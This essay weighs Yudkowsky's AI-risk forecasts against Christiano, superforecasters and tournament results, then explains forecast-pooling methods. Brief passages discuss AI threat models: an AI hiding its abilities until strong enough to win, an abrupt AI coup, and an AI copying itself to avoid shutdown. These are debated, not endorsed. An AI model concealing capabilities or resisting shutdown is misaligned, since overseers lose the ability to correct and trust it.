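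Bensinger thought that people should judge Yudkowsky mainly by the visible quality of his reasoning, since no simple experiment can test claims about future AI. In response to the comparison with high-school essays, he argued that a teenager who believes in a looming catastrophe and does nothing about it behaves worse than one who devotes his life to preventing it. That may be to Yudkowsky's credit, but it has no bearing on whether his probabilities were right. Bensinger's view of deference was close to Garfinkel's. He thought that people deferred to Yudkowsky far too much because they deferred too much in general, but that Yudkowsky deserved a large share of whatever deference remained.

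Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster then at OpenAI, made the strongest claim. He argued that Yudkowsky was the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk from about 2004 to 2014 and had been among the top ten since. (He later decided that Bostrom's record over twenty years was slightly better.) Kokotajlo compared Yudkowsky to the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw the atomic bomb and its dangers years before anyone else but also expected the Nazis to win the war.

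Kokotajlo later defended a forecast that another reader had cited against Yudkowsky. In 1999 Yudkowsky had called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level. Kokotajlo guessed that this implied about a 15% chance of its happening between 2025 and 2030, whereas nearly everyone else would have said 0% or at most 1%. If it happens in that period, the likelihood ratio will favor Yudkowsky over them by at least 15 to 1. However, the 15% is Kokotajlo's reconstruction, and Yudkowsky's forecast of nanotechnological war before 2015 appeared in the same sentence as the 2020 date.

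Even so, Kokotajlo called Yudkowsky's confidence ridiculously high. He advised readers to move towards "we're probably doomed", but not as far as 99%. He also advised them not to defer to Yudkowsky's criticisms of other people, whose positions Yudkowsky often seemed not to understand.

### Christiano's list

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gave dozens of reasons to expect disaster. Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, listing 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. Ngo and Garfinkel recommended Christiano's post, and Garfinkel thought it more useful than his own essay.

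Christiano agrees with most of what made Yudkowsky's views sound outlandish twenty years earlier. He thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and permanently take power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He expects that once AI has a large impact on the world, the world will become unrecognisable within years, and perhaps months. He also expects companies to be able to build profitable AI without solving the safety problem, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time.

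Yudkowsky and Christiano's most important disagreement is about learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky says that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters. Christiano agrees, but argues that researchers can learn useful things beforehand by studying deception and other failures in weaker systems, where a mistake is survivable.

He also doubts that an AI would hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win, because developers train systems to do impressive things, which tends to weed out any that hold back. He expects that before an AI can overpower everyone with nanotechnology, slightly weaker ones will have transformed research, including safety research. He also expects AI's ability to improve itself to grow gradually, with no single threshold.

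Several of Christiano's objections concern the evidence behind Yudkowsky's confidence. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to natural selection, which selected humans for spreading their genes without making that their goal. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because breeders choose the traits they want, and he thinks it supports a much more tentative conclusion. Yudkowsky also treats MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that accepts correction as a sign that none will work. Christiano replies that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

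Overall, Christiano concludes that Yudkowsky raises "many good considerations backed by pretty clear arguments" but makes assertions much stronger than those arguments support. This is close to Garfinkel's conclusion, but Christiano reached it by examining the arguments, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone chose the old forecasts fairly. But it relies on his own judgement of the same difficult questions, and he states most of his disagreements without much argument.

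Christiano also proposed a test. If the previous twenty years had confirmed Yudkowsky's way of thinking, as Yudkowsky seemed to believe, it should help him predict something observable better than other people could. Christiano offered to forecast any question Yudkowsky chose. The few relevant predictions by Yudkowsky that Christiano knew of were not encouraging. Yudkowsky had bet against the existence of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists found in 2012, and had expected AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry.

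### The Olympiad forecasts

By then Christiano and Yudkowsky had found one question on which they disagreed. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, records a probability of 8% for himself and at least 16% for Yudkowsky. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, for which Yudkowsky offered no figure. They compared forecasts but staked no money.

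Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding even this question. Christiano looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could make a surprising prediction. They found no clear disagreement of that kind that would be settled before what Christiano called "the end of days". Yudkowsky complained that he had already named several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before any catastrophe. Christiano offered to bet on fast growth, but they could not easily agree on when Yudkowsky would be paid if the world was about to end.

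The exact terms mattered too. An existing challenge required the AI's code to be public before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this requirement irrelevant, so he forecast only that the ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano later confirmed, in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on the betting site Manifold, that his own terms required the system to exist before the contest whose problems it solved, so that it could not have seen the answers. A Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard in 2024, but Christiano had said beforehand that silver would not count.

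AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet. It scored 35 of 42 points. The Manifold market resolved to yes, and a commenter under Christiano's post noted that Christiano had confirmed the result.

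Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability Christiano had, so the result favours him by a likelihood ratio of 2. Christiano had called this "1 bit of epistemic credit" in advance. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by a ratio of only 92 to 84, or about 1.1. Someone who had put the chance that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster at 10% should now put it at about 18%. Yudkowsky would have gained more credit if he had committed to a higher number, as Christiano invited him to.

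Even a ratio of 2 may be too high. Christiano first suggested that someone who had trusted the two equally should afterwards give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him. When a reader called this far too strong, Christiano moved it to a footnote and agreed that it would be unreasonable as general advice. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the forecast question for more than a few hours, and it tested a hunch about a field in which Christiano had never worked.

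Both men had also considered the event unlikely, and others did better. One commenter said 30%, which beats Yudkowsky's 16% by almost as much as his forecast beat Christiano's. Another reported betting the Manifold price down from 58% to 40%, which is still two and a half times Yudkowsky's figure. A third thought that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. The result is therefore better evidence that Christiano was too cautious than that Yudkowsky had special foresight.

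The forecast about the hardest problem narrowly came out in Christiano's favour. According to the forum post *hurtling through 2026*, every AI system failed the sixth problem in 2025. Several earned perfect scores at the next contest, in July 2026, but that was too late to count. Yudkowsky had given no figure, so the result is no reason for a listener to side with either of them.

Christiano had also written that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. The takeoff change is a real concession to one of Yudkowsky's main claims, and Christiano would have made it no matter who had made the winning forecast.

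### Strategic background and strategic judgement

The argument about deference resumed in November 2025, when a former MIRI researcher who writes as TsviBT published *The problem of graceful deference*. He called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the danger of extinction from AI, but said deferring to him had done harm. In his view, too many people had worked on technical problems and too few on persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. When people asked TsviBT in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he gave a long technical justification. He now wished he had said he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was.

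Wei Dai replied with a list of what Dai considered Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes:

- He tried to win by building a safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to race.
- He thought a small team could win that race while also solving the safety problem.
- He expected progress on hard problems to come too quickly, including in decision theory, which was still unsolved some sixteen years later.
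- He wrote so confidently that he encouraged people to defer to him, and did not push back when they did.
- He concentrated on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI, and neglected many others.

Dai said that these had seemed like obvious mistakes at the time, and reported arguing against them in posts and comments. This makes the list better evidence than criticism written in hindsight. The second and third items overlap with Garfinkel's examples, although Dai was judging plans and Garfinkel was judging forecasts.

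TsviBT thought Dai was comparing Yudkowsky with an imaginary, even better Yudkowsky, and should instead have considered a world in which Yudkowsky had written nothing. Yudkowsky's early papers on AI as a global risk and on the complexity of human values had drawn many people into the field. It was only after this objection that Dai distinguished between explaining the strategic background, which Yudkowsky did well, and judging strategy. TsviBT took skill at explaining the background as strong evidence of skill at judging strategy, and also said, with some hesitation, that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to improve the chances of persuading the world to stop.

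Another commenter wasn't sure the world was better off, since the same writings had drawn talented young people into building AI. TsviBT asked who could have predicted that in 2006 or 2010. The commenter thought someone might have, and added that a strategic error is still an error even if nobody could have foreseen it.

The exchange ended with TsviBT accusing Dai of misreading him and banning him from his posts. TsviBT later withdrew the accusation. By the time of the ban, they agreed on more than it appeared. TsviBT complained that people had deferred too much even to the best strategist available. Dai wanted to know why people who were going to spend their careers on AI risk had not used Yudkowsky's explanations to judge the strategy for themselves.

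### The 2025 book and the events of 2026

Two months earlier, in September 2025, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional forecast that humanity will go extinct if anyone builds a superhuman AI with methods like today's. Reviewers were divided, and many who took the danger seriously did not accept that extinction would be nearly certain. Their reviews can help readers find weak steps in the argument, but they provide no new outcomes for judging anyone's track record as a forecaster.

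Having Soares as a second author also doesn't add much independent support for the estimate. In the 2022 discussion, one commenter pointed out that Soares came to the field much later than Yudkowsky and arrived at roughly the same probability of doom. Another replied that nobody was likely to become head of MIRI without agreeing with Yudkowsky on this.

AI systems have since become much more capable, as the perfect Olympiad scores of 2026 show. This supports Yudkowsky against anyone who thought powerful AI was centuries away or impossible, and it makes Kokotajlo's reading of the 1999 forecast look better than it did. It does little to show whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right, because both expected very powerful AI. Silver in 2024, gold in 2025 and perfect scores in 2026 could be consistent with either view, since each step was fast but none was the sudden leap from a basement that Yudkowsky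 had once described.

News about AI's abilities does not settle the main disagreement, which is over how likely a superhuman AI would be to kill everyone. Suppose such news raises the chance that someone builds one by 2040 from 50% to 90%. A listener who thinks it would have a 20% chance of killing everyone should raise their estimate of the overall risk from 10% to 18%. A listener who puts that chance at 95% should go from 47.5% to 85.5%. Both have good reason to be more worried, but the second listener's estimate is still almost five times the first's.

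To bring the two estimates together, the listeners would need evidence about what happens once such a machine exists. Before then, the most useful evidence is whether safety methods developed on weaker systems keep working on stronger ones. Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal this way, while Yudkowsky expects the methods to fail at the point where failure is fatal. Repeated success on increasingly strong systems would support Christiano's view, but only modestly, because Yudkowsky's theory is also consistent with success up to that point.

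## When well-calibrated forecasters lack the argument

Garfinkel and Christiano both thought AI less likely to destroy humanity than Yudkowsky did, and the people with the best general forecasting records thought it less likely still. In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. But someone with an excellent record can still have missed the argument that matters most on a particular question, so distrusting Yudkowsky's numbers isn't enough reason to adopt the superforecasters' median instead.

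A forecaster's track record can hide the fact that they haven't heard an important argument. Suppose a forecaster answers 500 questions with perfect calibration except on five, where they say 2% because they haven't heard an argument that would justify 40%. If they said 2% about 100 events, including those five, about four will happen instead of two. But even if all 100 forecasts were calibrated, four or more of the events would happen about one time in seven. The mistake adds only 0.0014 to their Brier score, yet anyone deciding whether to prepare for one of those five events would be using a probability 20 times too low.

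### Foxes and hedgehogs

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts the best-known study of expert forecasting. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and wondered what "expert" could mean if that was possible. He collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. For a typical question, each expert gave the probabilities that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. Some of the experts did worse than a forecaster who picks at random.

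In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock divided the experts by how they thought into hedgehogs and foxes, names taken from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus. Hedgehogs explained most events with a single large idea, such as the power of free markets. Foxes took ideas from several schools of thought, and they forecast better. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range predictions about their own specialities.

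The study's result is a good reason to distrust the probabilities of a hedgehog, such as someone who has spent twenty years warning of one danger, but it is a weaker reason to reject the hedgehog's idea. The study compares averages over many questions, and a hedgehog applies the same idea to all of them. If the idea is relevant to one question in ten, the average mostly reflects how much it harms the forecasts on the other nine. Foxes also have to get their ideas from somewhere, and they may all be missing the relevant one until a hedgehog publishes it.

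### Finding the question and answering it

Tetlock later suggested that the people who ask the best questions may not be the best at answering them. In a 2016 *Wharton Magazine* article, Tetlock and Gardner compare Tom Friedman, a New York Times columnist, with Bill Flack, a retired hydrologist in Nebraska. Flack answered many questions in the intelligence community's tournament, and did well enough to become a superforecaster. Friedman had been writing for 35 years, but nobody could work out from his columns how good a forecaster he was. Tetlock and Gardner write that he may be good at it too, "but we just don't know that yet".

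They did find good questions in Friedman's columns. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, he asked whether Iraq was the way it was because of Saddam Hussein, or Saddam Hussein was the way he was because of Iraq. He didn't know the answer, and he supported the invasion, which many people consider a serious mistake. But his question raised the issue of what would happen once Saddam was gone. A forecaster could have predicted the exact day Baghdad fell without ever considering that issue.

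Tournaments tend to leave such questions out because, as Tetlock (2015) explained in *Edge Master Class 2015*, a tournament question needs a clear answer by a set date. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable, but a tournament has to ask about something like Spanish bond yields, which reveal only a little about the eurozone's stability. Tetlock proposed grouping many small questions that each bear on a large one. He also said that skill at explaining events is less closely correlated with skill at forecasting them than people often suppose. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that neatly defined tournament questions don't represent the messiness of real situations. A superforecaster's record therefore shows how well they answer questions that somebody else thought to ask.

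### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine the two kinds of knowledge in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from June to October. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them with others of their own type. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups argued again before each member submitted a new forecast.

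A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) and the discussion beneath it give these median estimates:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
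| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |

Much of the disagreement about AI risk may be about how easily anything could wipe out humanity, rather than about an argument the superforecasters missed. The AI experts gave higher estimates of AI risk than the superforecasters did, and the nuclear experts, a different set of people, gave higher estimates of nuclear risk by almost the same factor. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons.

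The experts were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about extinction is common in that movement. One reader also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

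Discussion hardly narrowed the gap, even among the most active participants. *The Extinction Tournament* (Scott Alexander, 2023) quotes one explanation from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met. The organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, so nobody spent long on the most important ones. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation.

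On this account, some superforecasters lacked the argument. Another participant commented on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, that the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one, and that only about a third of his group joined the discussion.

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. They note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the next few years. That pattern fits their explanation, but people who had good reason to expect danger only from machines far more capable than those of 2022 would make the same forecasts.

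Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%. He felt that a poll of well-motivated experts and proven forecasters ought to change his estimate, but he had already heard and rejected the arguments McCluskey reported. He lowered it to 20–25%, and observed that the participants had set him an example by refusing to defer to each other.

### After eighty hours of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller project in 2023 that tested whether more time and better participants would help. The researchers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, including on video calls.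 The median sceptic put in 80 hours.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers and the public having started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so by the end the sceptics knew the argument but thought it was weak. Moving from 0.12% to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of about 200, and they had heard nothing they considered nearly that strong.

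Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps could predict the future. The worried group began from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans drove large mammals to extinction on most continents. Both comparisons are reasonable, and a good record of forecasting elections and treaties doesn't show which of them applies to AI.

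The sceptics did say what would change their minds. They wanted real demonstrations of danger, such as independent testers finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate overall. On AI, both groups had expected too little, the superforecasters especially. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

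| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Yudkowsky gave the Olympiad result a probability of at least 16%, which was only twice Christiano's 8% but about seven times the superforecasters' estimate. The comparison is rough, because Yudkowsky was forecasting a result by the end of 2025 and the tournament's question had its own terms. Still, a listener would have done better on this question to follow either man than the forecasters with the best general records.

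The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more. In both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, so their errors on AI may come partly from a general habit of expecting little to change, and only partly from ignorance of the subject.

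That habit usually works. Individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Participants' accuracy on these questions did not predict their beliefs about long-run risk. Even the most accurate quarter did not differ noticeably from the rest in their views of the dangers by 2100.

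Two weaker clues point in opposite directions. The tournament also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say about the distant future, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. However, the superforecasters' advantage at this came from predicting other superforecasters, whom they may simply have known better. One reader of the institute's announcement noticed that some forecasters who had done well in Alexander's yearly contests, including the Samotsvety team, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that someone who shared the higher estimates was more likely to notice the pattern.

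### Todd's review

The forecasters repeated their mistake about AI after these results were known. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Many of the forecasts came from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that Todd had joined in August 2025. Todd predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, which was more than most of the panel expected. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time, which it could do by April.

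Experts were also far off on some questions. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, which its AI agents had found. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

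Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Choosing the midpoint is sensible when past spurts have usually faded, and a careful generalist would do the same.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026. They had underestimated what AI could do, but not how quickly the rest of the world would change in response. This matters for the argument about extinction because the sceptics' case depends on the world as a whole changing slowly.

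### Does calibration carry over?

This history may mean that people who are well calibrated on ordinary questions lose their calibration on unprecedented ones. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a forecasting anomaly, where techniques that work in every other field seem to fail. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. He adds that some experts don't think there is a problem with AI forecasting.

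Bad luck is a poor explanation of the tournament results, though those experts have a point. Unlikely things do happen to well-calibrated forecasters, and a single error about the pace of AI could have caused all the misses. But if the four AI outcomes in the table were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. Even if the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be at most 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. Forecasters made the same error again in 2025 and 2026, even though they had the earlier results.

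Superforecasters' skill also might not transfer to existential risk, since they earned their reputations on questions about the next two years at most. In the last year of the intelligence community's tournament, according to Tetlock, the status quo held about 70% of the time. Forecasters in that setting learn to look up how often something has happened and adjust a little. This works well for judging whether a dictator will fall, but it gives them much less to work with when nothing similar has happened before. Before the existential-risk tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks, because feedback is slow and good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

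Estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave different examples, the median was one in 15 million. Superforecasters are more used to thinking about probabilities, so their answers would probably vary less, but the tournament didn't test this. So the difference between 0.38% and 0.038% may mean less than it appears to.

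I think the case against relying on the superforecasters' 0.38% is strong, but it doesn't show that the right figure is higher. A forecaster who has lost their calibration can be wrong in either direction. The experts also underestimated AI, and they have no record of judging extinctions either.

### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating extinction?

Another reading is that errors about the speed of AI are weak evidence about whether it will kill everyone. The strongest evidence for this is that the sceptics in the 2023 project already expected very powerful AI. They gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, compared with the worried group's 88%. If they became certain of this and nothing else changed, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

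Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find the dangerous abilities that the sceptics had asked to see, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Questions about progress in many AI abilities and about AI's near-term effects on the economy mattered less.

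However, the date of arrival matters more than this suggests. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. Such harm included a halving of the population, extinction and widespread misery. The sceptics' low figure for 2100 depends partly on their belief that AI will take centuries to become dominant, and faster progress than they expected should make them less sure of that belief.

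Superforecasters who answered a survey after the 2022 tournament had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. They said that if human-level general AI arrived by 2070, the chance would be 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. If events moved so fast that everything they had expected by 2200 happened by 2100, their figures would imply a risk of about 3% this century, 13 times their original estimate. The experts gave 6% by 2100 on the same condition that such an AI arrived by 2070, so a large error about speed could explain much of the gap between the groups, but not all of it.

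The remaining disagreement is over whether a very capable AI would want to destroy humanity and could do so, and test scores are little evidence on either question. A listener who learns that superforecasters underestimated AI should raise their estimate, perhaps to several times its original value, but has no reason to raise it to 20%, let alone to Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that human-level general AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does say so, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine on the speed of AI, and the superforecasters' own answers imply that they should then put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% or more.

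## Turning a judgement of a forecaster into a weight

Anyone who consults several forecasters has to decide how much weight to give each one, even if the weights are equal. Suppose four people put the chance of some catastrophe at 5%. A fifth, who has an insight the others neglected but is usually overconfident, puts it at 99%.

### Two ways of averaging

The obvious approach is to average the probabilities, which statisticians call linear pooling. If each person has a probability p and a weight w, and the weights add up to 1,

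pooled probability = sum of w × p.

With weights of 20% each, the panel's answer is 23.8%.

The main alternative is log-odds pooling. The listener turns each probability into odds, averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability:

log of pooled odds = sum of w × log(p / (1 − p)).

This gives 19.2%, which is not very different. But the two rules respond quite differently when the fifth member becomes more or less confident.

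| Fifth member's estimate | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 23.0% | 14.6% |
| 99% | 23.8% | 19.2% |
| 99.99% | 24.0% | 37.4% |
| 99.9999% | 24.0% | 60.0% |

Linear pooling averages probabilities, so someone with a 20% weight can move this panel's estimate only between 4% and 24%. Log-odds pooling has no such limit, and one person can take the panel past 50% by giving an estimate close enough to 100%. Second-hand figures for Yudkowsky's estimate in 2022 ran from about 95% to 99.99%. A listener would need to know which figure was right to use log-odds pooling, but could ignore the difference under linear pooling.

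Linear pooling has its own weakness with rare events. If the other four had said 0.05%, a hundredth of their earlier estimate, the average would still be 19.8%, because the fifth member's 99% accounts for nearly all of it. The log-odds average would fall to 0.6%.

The right rule depends on why the members disagree. If exactly one of them is right and the listener has no idea which, the laws of probability require averaging the probabilities. The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a listener in that situation who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%.

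Log-odds pooling handles new evidence better than linear pooling, because the result doesn't depend on whether updating or pooling comes first. Suppose all five members learn of a warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 10. Log-odds pooling gives 70% whether the members update before the listener pools their estimates or the listener pools first and then updates. Linear pooling gives 48% if the members update first and 76% if the listener pools first.

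Neither rule can give an answer outside the range of the members' estimates, but the right answer sometimes lies outside it. In the coin example from Satopää and colleagues, two people who saw different tosses both say 2/3 when the right answer is 4/5. Satopää and colleagues use such cases to explain why forecasting researchers often extremise an average, or push it towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer.

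Extremising can move an estimate in the wrong direction when the event is rare. Suppose the panel's four cautious members each started at 1% and moved to 5% because of an independent piece of evidence. Each piece then has a likelihood ratio of about 5, and all four together justify an estimate of 88%. If the four had read the same report, the right estimate would be 5%. In both cases, extremising their average would lower it below 5%.

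### A lower weight or a corrected number

A listener who thinks the fifth member is overconfident can either give that person a low weight or correct the 99% first and give the corrected figure a substantial weight. Garfinkel's advice about Yudkowsky was closer to the first, since he wanted readers to defer to Yudkowsky no more than to any other intelligent person who had thought about AI risk for a reasonable time. Ngo preferred to adjust for overconfidence and still defer heavily.

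Suppose the fifth member has the same record as Forecaster B, whose 99% forecasts came true 40% of the time.

| Fifth member's figure and weight | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, weight 20% | 23.8% | 19.2% |
| 99%, weight 5% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| 40%, weight 20% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 40%, weight 40% | 19.0% | 12.7% |

On a single question, the listener can always make the two treatments agree. For example, 99% with a weight of 5% has the same effect on the linear average as 40% with a weight of 13%. The treatments differ when the listener applies them to other questions, because a low weight reduces the influence of the forecaster's good numbers as well as the bad ones. Suppose the four members next give some event a 20% chance and the fifth says 5%. B's 5% forecasts came true 6.7% of the time, so this figure needs hardly any correction. With a weight of 5%,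 the fifth member lowers the linear average only to about 19%. With the corrected figure and a weight of 40%, the average falls to about 15%.

B's full record shows how much accuracy this loses. Forecaster A, who always said 20%, had a Brier score of 0.160, and B's corrected forecasts scored 0.133. Mixing B's uncorrected forecasts into A's with a weight of 5% gives 0.153, while the best possible weight, about 29%, gives 0.139. The 5% weight therefore achieves only about a quarter of the improvement on A's score that correction does, compared with about four fifths for the best weight.

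Correction needs more information, though, because the listener must have enough resolved forecasts to estimate how often the person's 99% comes true. A mistake in that estimate can change the result a lot. With a weight of 40%, the linear average should be 7% if the 99% really means 10%, and 35% if it means 80%. A listener who instead distrusts the fifth member and uses a weight of 5% gets 9.7% in both cases. That is safer when there is no record, although the 5% is then also a guess.

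One way to check such a guess is to convert it into a likelihood ratio. Moving the panel from 5% to 23.8% has the same effect as persuading all four cautious members to accept an argument with a likelihood ratio of about 6. Moving it to 9.7% corresponds to a ratio of about 2. Members who have heard the fifth member's argument can judge which ratio better matches its strength.

### Cooke's classical model

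In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of calculating weights from experts' performance. Analysts have since used his method, the classical model, to estimate the risks of nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the procedure in detail.

The analyst first collects test questions from the experts' own field. The analyst must know the answers or be about to learn them, and the experts must not know them. In one study, food-safety experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, while Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15.

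Experts give three values for each quantity, chosen so that the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the lowest, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one, and a 95% chance of lying below the highest. They use the same format for the questions the analyst really wants answered.

The analyst then gives each expert a calibration score. The three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If there are M test questions, p is the share of answers that should fall in an interval, and s is the share that did, the mismatch is

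2M × sum of s × ln(s / p).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. With ten questions, the best possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when one, four, four and one of the true answers fall in the four intervals. An overconfident expert with counts of three, two, two and three scores about 0.002.

An expert could score well for calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrow ranges. This score compares the expert's distribution with a flat distribution over a range wide enough to include every expert's answers. If the expert gives an interval probability p, and the interval covers a share r of that range, the score for one question is the sum of p × ln(p / r) over all the intervals. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers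 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

Finally, the analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by their average information score, usually sets the weight of badly calibrated experts to zero, and scales the remaining products so that they add up to 1. The scaled products are the weights for a linear average of the experts' distributions.

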